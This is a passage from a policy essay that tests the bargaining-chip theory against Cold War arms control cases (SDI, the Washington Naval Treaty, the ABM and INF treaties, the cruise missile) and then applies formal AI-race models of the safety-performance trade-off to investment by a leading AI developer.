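The United States spent about 7 percent of its output on defence in 1983, half the Soviet share. Much of this difference comes from the size of the two economies. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) reports that Soviet output peaked in 1970 at 57 percent of American output, according to a CIA estimate that many economists consider far too generous. At that ratio, the Soviet Union had to spend about 1.75 percent of its output to match each 1 percent that the United States spent. It also did more than match American spending, since the CIA put the dollar cost of Soviet military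 programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, against $204 billion for the United States.

The burden became harder to bear as the economy slowed. Soviet growth had been falling since 1960 and dropped sharply from the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office in March 1985, the American economy grew an average of one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Brooks and Wohlforth compare this with Britain, which grew 0.8 points a year more slowly than Germany between 1893 and 1913 and rethought its whole foreign policy. They argue that slow growth was worse for the Soviet Union because its poorly made goods needed constant replacement and because it had only one rival to measure itself against.

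Military spending contributed to the slowdown. Noren describes a 1983 CIA paper that listed the military's priority among the reasons for poor industrial performance, along with congested railways and shortages of raw materials and energy. Even the lowest believable figure, Gorbachev's 9 percent, was well above the American share. The Soviet economy was under strain by all of these measures except the defence minister's.

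### Did American spending add to it?

American military spending rose quickly in the 1980s. According to *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, Reagan accelerated an increase that Jimmy Carter had begun, and the Pentagon's budget in 1985 was almost twice that of 1980. Bershidsky's figures show that the increase was closer to 50 percent after inflation.

Soviet spending did not follow American spending at first. Soviet weapons purchases stopped growing in 1975, before Reagan became president, and stayed level until 1984. Total military spending kept growing, but slowly. One explanation, which the Los Angeles Times attributed to Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, is that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have thought the foreign threat was manageable and their existing purchases were sufficient.

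History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* argues that the Soviet government responded to Reagan by strengthening its own forces, but the CIA's estimates show no jump in Soviet weapons purchases during his first term. The estimates don't help Reagan's admirers either, because a Soviet Union that barely reacted to American spending (Richardson's b close to zero) spent little extra in response.

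The best evidence that American spending added to the Soviet defence burden comes from 1985 to 1987, when Soviet military spending grew faster, with a spurt in purchases of aircraft and missiles. Noren treats the American role as an open question. A delayed reaction is plausible, because Soviet planners used intelligence about Western weapons programmes when they drew up their five-year defence plans. But military spending stayed between 14 and 16 percent of output from 1960 to 1990. Even if that whole range reflected a response to Reagan, the extra burden would be about 2 percent of output. That is a real burden for an economy growing at about 2 percent a year, but far too small to explain its collapse.

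Other causes of the crisis had little to do with the Pentagon's budget. Noren lists the fall in energy prices after 1985, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, several years of bad farming weather, and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which cut government revenue. Gorbachev also introduced partial reforms that weakened central planning before markets could replace it.

### How Moscow answered Star Wars

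SDI should have been a good test of the spending argument, since competing with it would have required advanced technology, where the Soviet Union was weakest. Pavel Podvig's 2017 article *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

Soviet officials paid little attention to Reagan's programme at first. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983 and devoted none of them to questions linked to it. A panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of lasers and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. But the defence industry saw a chance to get more money, and in July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the leadership approved two very large programmes, D-20 for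 ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons.

Most of the projects in SK-1000 already existed, although on paper it was the expensive race that SDI's supporters hoped for. Officials put nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite programme into it, including the Mir space station, probably because this gave them more reliable funding. The leadership did not commit to deploying anything, and asked only for a technical base by 1995 in case it needed a defence system. Most of the projects never got beyond research on paper.

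Soviet industry had been working on Skif, an anti-satellite laser, since 1976. In 1985 the government ordered a test flight for the following year, although the spacecraft would be little more than a mock-up. By early 1987 the leadership was worried that the flight would damage the arms talks, and officials removed every experiment that resembled a weapons test. The spacecraft was launched in May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

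The Soviet government then turned to cheaper methods. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked the military and industry for ways to defeat an American missile defence. Engineers proposed missiles that finished their powered flight sooner, rotated so that a laser could not heat one spot, or released decoys. One design would have given the largest Soviet missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face many targets almost immediately. A companion programme, Kontseptsiya-R, would have attacked the American satellites. Soviet officials estimated it would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000.

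The Americans could have anticipated this. Noren cites an earlier Pentagon study, described in Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, of the cost of protecting American industry from nuclear attack. It found that for each extra dollar the Soviet Union spent on offensive forces, the United States would have to spend three dollars to save 70 percent of its industry, or two dollars to save 60 percent. Missile defence was close to the opposite of what Marshall recommended, because the countermeasures cost less than the defence itself.

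Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it substantially increased the military burden. He admits that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judges the programmes by what the industry built and tested. Kataev worked on defence industry, so his papers may contain less about how much the Politburo worried over the economy. But they directly record how officials responded to SDI, and they do not support the idea that it forced the Soviet Union into ruinous spending.

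SDI also led to new offensive weapons. In 1987 the Soviet Union began work on Albatros, a missile with a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid the shield. It cancelled the missile in 1989 but tested the glider in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence system.

### From deadlock to the 1987 treaty

Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks in November 1983, when American intermediate-range missiles began to arrive in Europe. A year later they agreed to return. Podvig finds no significant change in Moscow's positions between those dates. He thinks SDI made the return harder, because the Soviet side wanted to settle the question of space weapons before discussing missile cuts. By the end of Reagan's first term, his build-up had not produced a major concession.

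Supporters of the build-up can answer that economic strain takes time to affect policy, and that three elderly Soviet leaders died in under three years. This is a fair explanation for the delay, but it makes the theory harder to test. American budgets had been rising for years by the time Gorbachev took power, so either the spending or the change of leader could have caused the Soviet move toward arms control.

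Many scholars give the credit to new ideas. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that American pressure probably prolonged the conflict, and that Gorbachev ended it because he thought differently about security. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) stresses contacts between Soviet and Western scientists. Velikhov, for example, led a second group that worked closely with Americans and published its own criticisms of SDI. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) also argues that Reagan's empathy and willingness to talk mattered more than his weapons.

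Brooks and Wohlforth think such accounts underestimate the economy's influence. In their view, Soviet decline made the old foreign policy too costly, and the new ideas caught on largely because of that. Gorbachev said in December 1984 that only much faster growth would let the country enter the new millennium as a great power. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* examines the related dispute over whether economic decline had begun to change Soviet policy before 1985, which would mean that Gorbachev himself mattered less.

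Soviet economic decline and American pressure are different causes, however. Brooks and Wohlforth attribute the Soviet retreat to an economic slowdown that began in 1960 and worsened in the mid-1970s. Their argument supports the view that economic strain changed Soviet policy, but it would still apply if American spending had stayed at its 1980 level. Reagan's build-up could have added to the strain by making it more expensive to keep up, and the 2 percent of output calculated above is a generous estimate of that addition.

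Gorbachev's first months in power fit neither theory well. A leader who had already rejected the arms race would not have approved D-20 and SK-1000, and an exhausted country would not have increased its military spending for three years. Podvig's explanation is that Soviet officials who doubted the defence industry's plans had no alternative to offer until talks with the Americans resumed in earnest at the Geneva summit of November 1985. As the talks progressed, the industry found it harder to justify its programmes. On this account, negotiation reduced Soviet military ambitions, whereas in the spending argument reduced ambitions led to negotiation.

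At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but only as part of a package that limited SDI. According to Reagan's account in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the two men had greatly narrowed their differences, but the Soviet side insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. In the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he describes the summit as a story of missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

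In February 1987 the Soviet leadership stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI, although Reagan had conceded nothing on SDI. Minutes published by the National Security Archive record part of the Politburo's discussion. One speaker warned that the Americans would otherwise drag out the talks and win time to develop SDI, and said that separating the issues would make a big impression on world opinion. Yegor Ligachev, the party's second-ranking official, supported cutting medium-range missiles at once and said "our defense will not be weaker as a result". Gorbachev agreed, adding that Western Europe would not otherwise consent to remove the American missiles there. Nobody in this exchange mentioned the cost of the arms race.

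Podvig thinks Soviet leaders made the decision because they no longer feared SDI, knowing they could defeat it cheaply. Admirers of SDI can instead read the decision as a surrender by a country that had lost hope of stopping the programme. The dates are a slight problem for Podvig, because the countermeasure plans did not reach the Defence Council until July 1987. But work on them had begun in October, and a January memo had already covered what to do if both sides halved their forces and the United States then abandoned the treaty limiting missile defences. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes how Gorbachev next pressed for a 50 percent cut in long-range nuclear weapons, which also supports Podvig's reading. A smaller attack is easier to stop, so a country that still believed in the shield would have had good reason to keep those missiles.

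Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, with what the State Department's *Milestones* calls "intrusive inspections". Economic strain does not explain the inspections well, because it gives a government a reason to own fewer missiles but no obvious reason to let foreign inspectors count them. The savings also came later. Gorbachev announced a 14.2 percent cut in military spending in 1989. According to Podvig, moving resources from the military to civilian industry was not a prominent subject in internal discussions until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

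There is still a good case that the fear of future costs made Moscow want an agreement. Soviet leaders were extremely worried about the military burden, and Podvig finds that they doubted they could stop their own defence industry from building a Soviet version of SDI. Limiting the American programme would have protected them from both the added burden and the pressure from industry. A spending commitment is supposed to work this way, by raising the prospect of an expensive race, and this race had hardly begun. But Moscow wanted the limit to apply to the United States, which was ahead. Reagan could have had deep cuts in Soviet missiles at Reykjavik if he had been willing to confine SDI to the laboratory, but he valued SDI more than the cuts.

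## Promising to build unless limits are agreed

To use a programme as a bargaining chip, its owner has to convince the rival that it will build if there is no agreement and stop if there is one. At Reykjavik, Reagan could have traded limits on SDI for deep cuts in Soviet missiles, but he wanted to keep the programme.

### The double credibility problem

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to come with an assurance, because people who expect to be punished whether or not they comply have no reason to comply. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he also distinguished threats from warnings. A state that announces a weapon it wants anyway is giving a warning, and only needs to be telling the truth. If it would rather not pay for the weapon, it is making a threat, and has to commit itself to building it, for example by staking its reputation or starting work.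 A promise also needs commitment when whoever makes it would gain by breaking it.

For a bargaining chip, a simple inequality combines the two requirements. Suppose the people who decide think the finished programme is worth b, and finishing it will cost a further r. Limits on the rival are worth L to them. Without an agreement, they go on building only if b is greater than r. With one, they stop only if L is greater than b − r, which is what they lose by stopping. The chip works if both are true:

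0 < b − r < L

The numbers in the next table are invented. The programme costs 80 in total and is worth 60 when finished, and limits on the rival are worth 30.

| Spent so far | Still to pay (r) | Gain from finishing (b − r) | Without an agreement | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | −20 | Drops the programme | Stops |
| 30 | 50 | 10 | Builds | Stops |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | Builds | Keeps building |

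At first the threat is a bluff, because the owner would lose 20 by carrying it out. Spending on the programme leaves less to pay, so once the owner has spent more than 20, it will finish the programme if there is no deal. Once it has spent more than 50, it will finish even if the rival offers limits. This spending also makes the bargaining chip expensive. An owner that signs after spending 25 gets limits worth 30, but one that signs after spending 40 has paid more than the limits are worth.

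Jobs and military attachment raise b. Shipyards and missile plants employ voters, and officers build careers and war plans around a weapon. These interests make the rival more certain that the programme will go ahead and less certain that a treaty could stop it. Profitable data centres have the same effect in AI, because their owners have a financial reason to build them whether or not limits are agreed.

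The inequality also assumes that the rival would notice if the owner kept building, and would then drop its own limits. An owner that could finish the programme in secret would get both L and b − r, so the rival would have little reason to trust its promise without verification.

The threat to build and the promise not to build if limits are agreed may also depend on different people. In the United States, Congress votes the money and the president negotiates the treaty, with advice from the armed forces. A rival may therefore doubt both that Congress values a programme enough to fund it and that the Pentagon, which may value it more, would give it up.

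Amy Woolf, a former congressional analyst, objects in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (2020) that a weapon cannot be both a sign of firm commitment and a bargaining chip to be given up. She is right if commitment means wanting the weapon no matter what the other side offers. But a government can sincerely prefer to build if there is no agreement and still prefer an agreement to building, provided the inequality holds.

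### Scrapping battleships in 1922

The Washington naval conference is the best example of a richer state trading away a building programme. In 1916 Congress authorised ten battleships and six battle cruisers, which would have helped give the United States the strongest fleet in the world. The First World War delayed them, but by late 1921 the navy had finished one and was building the other fifteen.

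The programme put both rivals under economic strain. Britain had ended the war owing the United States more than $4 billion. Japan had its own plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and naval spending made up nearly a third of its state budget in 1921.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference in November 1921 with an offer to scrap 30 capital ships, including all 15 under construction, on which the United States had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. For the fleets that remained, he proposed a ratio of 5:5:3 between the United States, Britain and Japan.

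Churchill's naval holiday would have kept Britain ahead of Germany, whereas Hughes offered Britain equality and proposed to scrap more American ships than either rival would lose. He also named the ships publicly, which made his assurance unusually specific. But Japan was attached to the *Mutsu*, a newly finished battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for, and refused to give it up. In return, the United States completed two of the ships it had offered to scrap and Britain built two new ones.

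Japan wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60. But Herbert Yardley's code-breaking office in New York was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. In one of 28 November, Tokyo told its delegates to accept 60 percent if they had to, provided the powers froze their fortifications in the Pacific. Rivals normally hide the least they will accept, but Hughes now knew Japan's minimum, which helped him get better terms. The bargaining range existed anyway, because Japan was prepared to accept 60 percent whether or not the Americans knew.

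In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan also got a ban on further American fortification of the Philippines and Guam, with similar restrictions on British and Japanese islands. John D. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, uses the treaty to show how rivals can each gain a different advantage from the same agreement. (He is not the Maurer who studied Churchill's naval holiday.) The United States kept a ten-to-six lead in battleship tonnage, but its lack of fortified bases in the western Pacific left Japan with a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. This fits Huntington's observation that a state that retreats further from its goals needs compensation elsewhere.

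Admiral Katō Tomosaburō concluded that Japan could not afford a race with the United States, and as both navy minister and chief delegate, he had the power to act on that conclusion. He accepted the ratio over the objections of his own naval adviser. In Germany before 1914, by contrast, the treasury had wanted to save money but could not overrule Tirpitz.

Hughes may have bargained with American ships that Congress would never have paid to finish. Senator William Borah proposed in December 1920 that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to halve their naval building, and the Senate backed him the following May without a dissenting vote. But the hulls were already in the yards, some well advanced, and finishing them would have cost less than starting again. Japan would also have had to keep paying for its own fleet while it waited to see what Congress would do. Even a doubtful threat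 to build may be enough against a rival under that much financial strain.

The treaty needed no inspectors, because shipyards took years to build a battleship and could not easily hide one. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, so countries competed to build those instead until another treaty limited them in 1930. Meanwhile, Congress left the American navy below the strength the treaties allowed, which gave Japan less reason to fear a renewed race.

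By the early 1930s, officers who resented the ratio had gained control of the Japanese navy. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty system, and two years later it was free of the limits. It then began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The bargain had lasted almost fifteen years, until the people in charge in Tokyo no longer thought the savings were worth the lower rank.

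### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a treaty to limit them because building a defence would be expensive and unpopular, but he thought conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. The Soviet Union turned him down at a summit in June 1967. David Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, suggests that Moscow did not want to give up a lead in missile defence or freeze its offensive forces while it was still catching up. His study *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (2025) presents the treaty that followed as a successful case of building and negotiating at the same time.

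Johnson's administration then announced a limited system to protect cities, and in March 1969 Richard Nixon's administration replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for a dozen sites mainly protecting missile and bomber bases. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger initially wanted Safeguard as a working defence against small or accidental launches, not as a bargaining chip, and did not intend the sharp limits of the later treaty.

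The threat to build Safeguard was weak. In August 1969 the Senate considered an amendment that would have denied money for the system while still paying for research. It failed by 50 votes to 51, with Vice President Spiro Agnew casting the deciding vote. Opponents tried again in 1970 and failed. The administration used the bargaining chip argument in that debate. According to Woolf, some members thought research alone would give the negotiators enough to bargain with, while others replied that without a commitment to deploy Safeguard there would be nothing to trade.

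John D. Maurer's account of the negotiations describes how the narrow vote changed the American position. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviet one, and wanted all twelve sites. By late 1969 they had concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve, so they began to support a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had allowed the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already wanted very low limits because they thought missile defences were dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two bases for each side, and Moscow immediately accepted low levels in principle.

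In this account, Congress's reluctance to build led to the American offer. Laird and Packard turned to a treaty because they expected Congress not to support the buildup they were threatening. This partly reverses the story in which a president builds a system to make the other side negotiate.

The Pentagon also nearly undid its own assurance. Senate debates in the summer of 1970 made it seem that Congress might fund more sites if they protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the April offer. In 1971 the Pentagon demanded four American sites for each Soviet one. The negotiators retreated to two for one, but Moscow held to the equal numbers that Washington had first proposed. The Pentagon then suggested putting several short-range interceptors beside each missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept its single site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided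 that only equal limits were negotiable. In terms of the inequality, finishing the programme became more attractive to the Pentagon as funding became more likely, so it wanted larger concessions in return for stopping.

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The United States opened its site in North Dakota and closed it within about a year because it was not worth the cost.

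Laird's side made sure the treaty itself preserved the American option to build. It let both countries keep testing some systems and researching others, and allowed either to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Supporters of a complete ban argued that it would be much easier to verify, since any test would reveal a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing. In June 2002 the United States used its right to withdraw.

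As evidence that Safeguard persuaded Moscow, Cooper points to the change from refusal in 1967 to a treaty in 1972, with American building in between. Woolf replies that Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had in Congress, and that they may have wanted limits because of their own doubts about the cost and technology. She concedes that the talks cannot be rerun without Safeguard. John D. Maurer notes that historians also have few Soviet documents. Moscow's quick acceptance in 1970 is consistent with both views, since it could reflect fear of American technology or a decision that missile defence was a poor investment.

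Another American programme may have mattered more. In 1970 the United States began to deploy MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. They could overwhelm a defence for much less than the defender would spend to keep up, and the Soviet Union took five years to match them. MIRVs made Soviet missile defences less useful, so they may have helped to produce the ABM Treaty. But they were not a bargaining chip, because the United States did not give them up in return. The companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that this agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. Pressure of this kind can secure limits on one weapon while speeding up the race in another.

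### Missiles in Europe

On 12 December 1979 the NATO allies announced that the United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983, and would meanwhile offer Moscow talks to limit such weapons on both sides. The American missiles were still in development when the allies made this threat. They were responding mainly to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had about 140 SS-20 launchers by the end of 1979 and was adding three to five a month.

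The Soviet government long doubted the threat. Moscow encouraged the protest movements across Western Europe that opposed the missiles. In early discussions in 1980, it offered to stop adding SS-20s, but not to remove any, if NATO cancelled its entire deployment. Formal talks began in 1981, but the Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983.

The assurance was also unclear at first. Woolf notes that NATO said it needed to modernise its weapons even if Moscow limited the SS-20, because it worried that its existing weapons had too little range and that the United States might not risk its own cities for Europe. The Carter administration wanted equal limits, which would have left some missiles in place. In November 1981, Reagan changed the offer to the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union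 gave up all its missiles of this kind.

Some American officials suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, had chosen terms that Moscow was sure to reject. Cooper also reports another explanation for making the offer global, which is that Japan objected to any agreement that would let the Soviet Union move its missiles to Asia. Whatever Perle intended, the zero option was a clear public assurance that the United States would give up every missile in this class.

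The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 made that offer legally binding. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By Woolf's count, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow had rejected intrusive checks in the early 1980s, but the treaty let inspectors visit bases, storage sites and elimination sites, and each country kept permanent monitors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2020), nobody could have imagined today's on-site inspections when Nixon and Brezhnev signed their agreements in 1972.

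Most American officials who worked on the treaty believe the deployments were decisive. Elaine Bunn, then a career official at the Pentagon, told Cooper they were "absolutely essential". Woolf answers that the deployments at first drove the Soviet Union out of the talks, and that Gorbachev's wish to transform his country mattered at least as much. Cooper calls this somewhat disingenuous, because Moscow agreed to return to the talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power.

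Cooper is right about the date, but agreeing to talk fell far short of accepting the zero option, and Soviet positions had changed little by then. The Politburo discussion of February 1987 is better evidence for his side. In it, Gorbachev treated a separate deal as the way to get the American missiles out of Western Europe, so the missiles gave him a reason to negotiate. But the change of leader still seems necessary to explain why the Soviet Union was willing to concede so much and to admit inspectors.

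Economic strain played only a small part in this. Matching 572 missiles would not have been a heavy burden for the Soviet Union, which already had more missiles of this type. The Pershing II worried Moscow because it could hit command centres with very little warning. Cooper criticises Woolf for focusing on spending and omitting the strategic and psychological effect of the deployments. His defence of bargaining chips is persuasive here, but it gives little support to the idea of exhausting a rival economically.

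His argument is also about a country that is catching up. He describes the United States as racing from behind to close a gap and convince Moscow that it could not keep an advantage. He notes that the two superpowers swapped positions on a nuclear freeze as their fortunes changed. In 1967 the United States was ahead in offensive forces and proposed a freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union favoured a freeze and the Reagan administration opposed it because it believed a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead. A leader in AI that hopes to use his method would have to explain why a follower that is gaining ground should stop.

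### The cruise missile that was too good to trade

In June 1972, within a month of the signing of the ABM Treaty, the Pentagon proposed a long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead, for submarines. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, finds that the two men most responsible, Laird and his research director John Foster, had no clear or convincing reason for it. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up. Foster worried that improved air defences might stop ballistic warheads.

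Kissinger backed the missile programme in 1973 partly as a bargaining chip. The Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing unless the United States had something similar.

By early 1975 Soviet leaders were deeply concerned about the missile, while the Americans still had no settled role for it. The United States could have traded it without losing a weapon its armed forces relied on. Instead, engineers improved it and the military found more uses for it. The missile was about 20 feet long, flew more than 2,000 miles in tests and was expected to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. On radar it looked roughly the size of a seagull. NATO allies wanted a version for Europe, and after Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, the version launched from older bombers became central to American plans. Huisken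 concludes that this growing enthusiasm left American negotiators with less and less room to accept limits.

A bargaining chip can stop working because the remaining cost in the inequality falls, but the cruise missile stopped working as one mainly because it became more valuable to its owner. The people who started the programme could hardly have ruled this out, because they did not yet know what the missile was for.

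A limit would have been hard to verify anyway, because inspectors could not reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead by looking at it, watching its test flights or noting what carried it. The second strategic arms treaty, signed in June 1979, counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles under a shared ceiling. A protocol barred deployment of the ground- and sea-launched versions until the end of 1981, but that ban would expire before the United States was ready to deploy them. The Senate never approved the treaty.

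The Soviet Union developed its own air-launched cruise missile. American officials revealed in February 1979 that the Soviets had been testing it over about 750 miles, and Huisken estimates that by 1975 or 1976 they had committed to developing it. He finds no evidence that the prospect of both sides having such missiles influenced the United States' decisions about its own. The United States had even been cutting its air defences in the early 1970s.

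The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* claims this was the normal outcome. During the strategic arms talks, supporters presented almost every new American weapon as a bargaining chip at some point, and the Pentagon deployed all of them in large numbers except the ABM. By then, the United States was planning to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles. The article concludes that bargaining chips produce "agreements to arm".

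Kissinger had the opposite complaint. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* conveys his frustration that domestic opponents had cancelled or delayed the B-1, the MX missile, the Trident II missile and other weapons, which left him with no new weapons to back up his negotiating position. The two complaints are compatible. Delays weakened the threat to build while Kissinger was negotiating, but Reagan's administration later went ahead with the MX and the Trident II and revived the B-1, which gave Moscow reason to doubt that a cancelled American programme would stay cancelled.

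The MX, a large missile with up to ten warheads, shows that a weapon can be defended as a bargaining chip for years without being traded away. A presidential commission defended it in 1983 partly as a way to win cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to cancel it, and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 (START) did not restrain it. Cooper sees more success because the United States eventually limited production of the MX and cancelled its plans for mobile missiles. Woolf also thinks that new American weapons slowed the talks because negotiators had to agree on how to count each one. START took nine years, compared with four for the 1972 agreements.

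One type of cruise missile did become a successful bargaining chip. The 464 ground-launched missiles in NATO's 1979 plan belonged to the same family as the submarine weapon of 1972, with the same engine and guidance system. In 1987 the United States agreed to destroy all of the 464 that it had deployed. The Pentagon valued the weapon but could accept this loss because the INF Treaty did not cover the versions launched from ships, submarines and aircraft.

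| Case | Threat to build | Assurance of stopping | Economic strain on rivals | Verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Treaty, 1922 | Doubtful in Congress, but with fifteen ships under construction | Strong, with an offer to scrap named ships | Heavy | Easy, because battleships are hard to hide | Limits held until the end of 1936 |
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | Weak, with a one-vote margin in the Senate | Mixed, because the Pentagon tried to raise its price | Unclear | Difficult for research and testing | ABM Treaty, which lasted until 2002 |
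| NATO missiles, 1979–87 | Doubtful until deployment began in 1983 | Clear after the zero option | Small | On-site inspections | INF Treaty, which eliminated the whole class |
| Long-range cruise missile, 1972–79 | Increasingly strong | Increasingly weak | Little evidence of any | Very difficult | Weak limits, then large-scale deployment |

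## What models of AI races say a leader's investment does

In the naval and nuclear cases, a rival that wanted to keep up had to build more ships or missiles. A follower in an AI race can also speed up by shifting time and computing power away from safety work, which researchers call the safety-performance trade-off. A leader's investment can therefore change how carefully both sides work as well as how much they build. Formal models of AI races give different results on whether the follower then backs down, keeps pace or cuts back on safety, mainly because their assumptions about how much a lead is worth differ.

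### Small leads and large ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and several later models extend it. Each team receives a random level of capability and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, a disaster hurts everyone.

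Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader works at safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if s is at most Δ/e. The leader chooses safety level Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e.

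| Size of lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

These figures support outspending the follower. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. The follower loses the race either way, but when it is close behind, the leader has to take more risks to stay ahead. If the follower matches the extra investment, the lead stays at 0.2 and the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent.

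Teams in this model cannot buy capability, so applying it to investment goes beyond what Armstrong and colleagues showed. They also found that additional competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and every team's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. A leader that deters one follower may still have others close behind.

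### What a visible build-up tells the rival

A spending commitment can put pressure on others only if they can see it, but in the 2013 model, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, there is no risk if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both. At lower enmity, the risk can be lower when both teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

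Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version a state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k is capability minus safety. A lead of 0.2 in k gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 98 percent if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves the odds of winning more.

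Making capabilities public reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. But this result is an average over many possible gaps between states. A leader that advertises its data centres reduces the danger only if the follower learns that it is far behind. If McGuire is right that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the United States may not have a large enough lead for this to work.

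Ignorance of a rival's progress can also keep a race going. One example is the American atomic bomb project, which continued partly because the United States did not know how little progress Germany had made. Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein in 1947 as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the eventual loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. This is a problem for a leader that wants to win safely by outspending its rivals, because a rival that ends up losing can still cause a disaster during the race.

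### Cheaper compute and dearer compute

In both of these models, capability is fixed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competitors choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. This makes it the most useful of these models for studying investment. Performance (p) and safety (s) depend on the compute spent on each:

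p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

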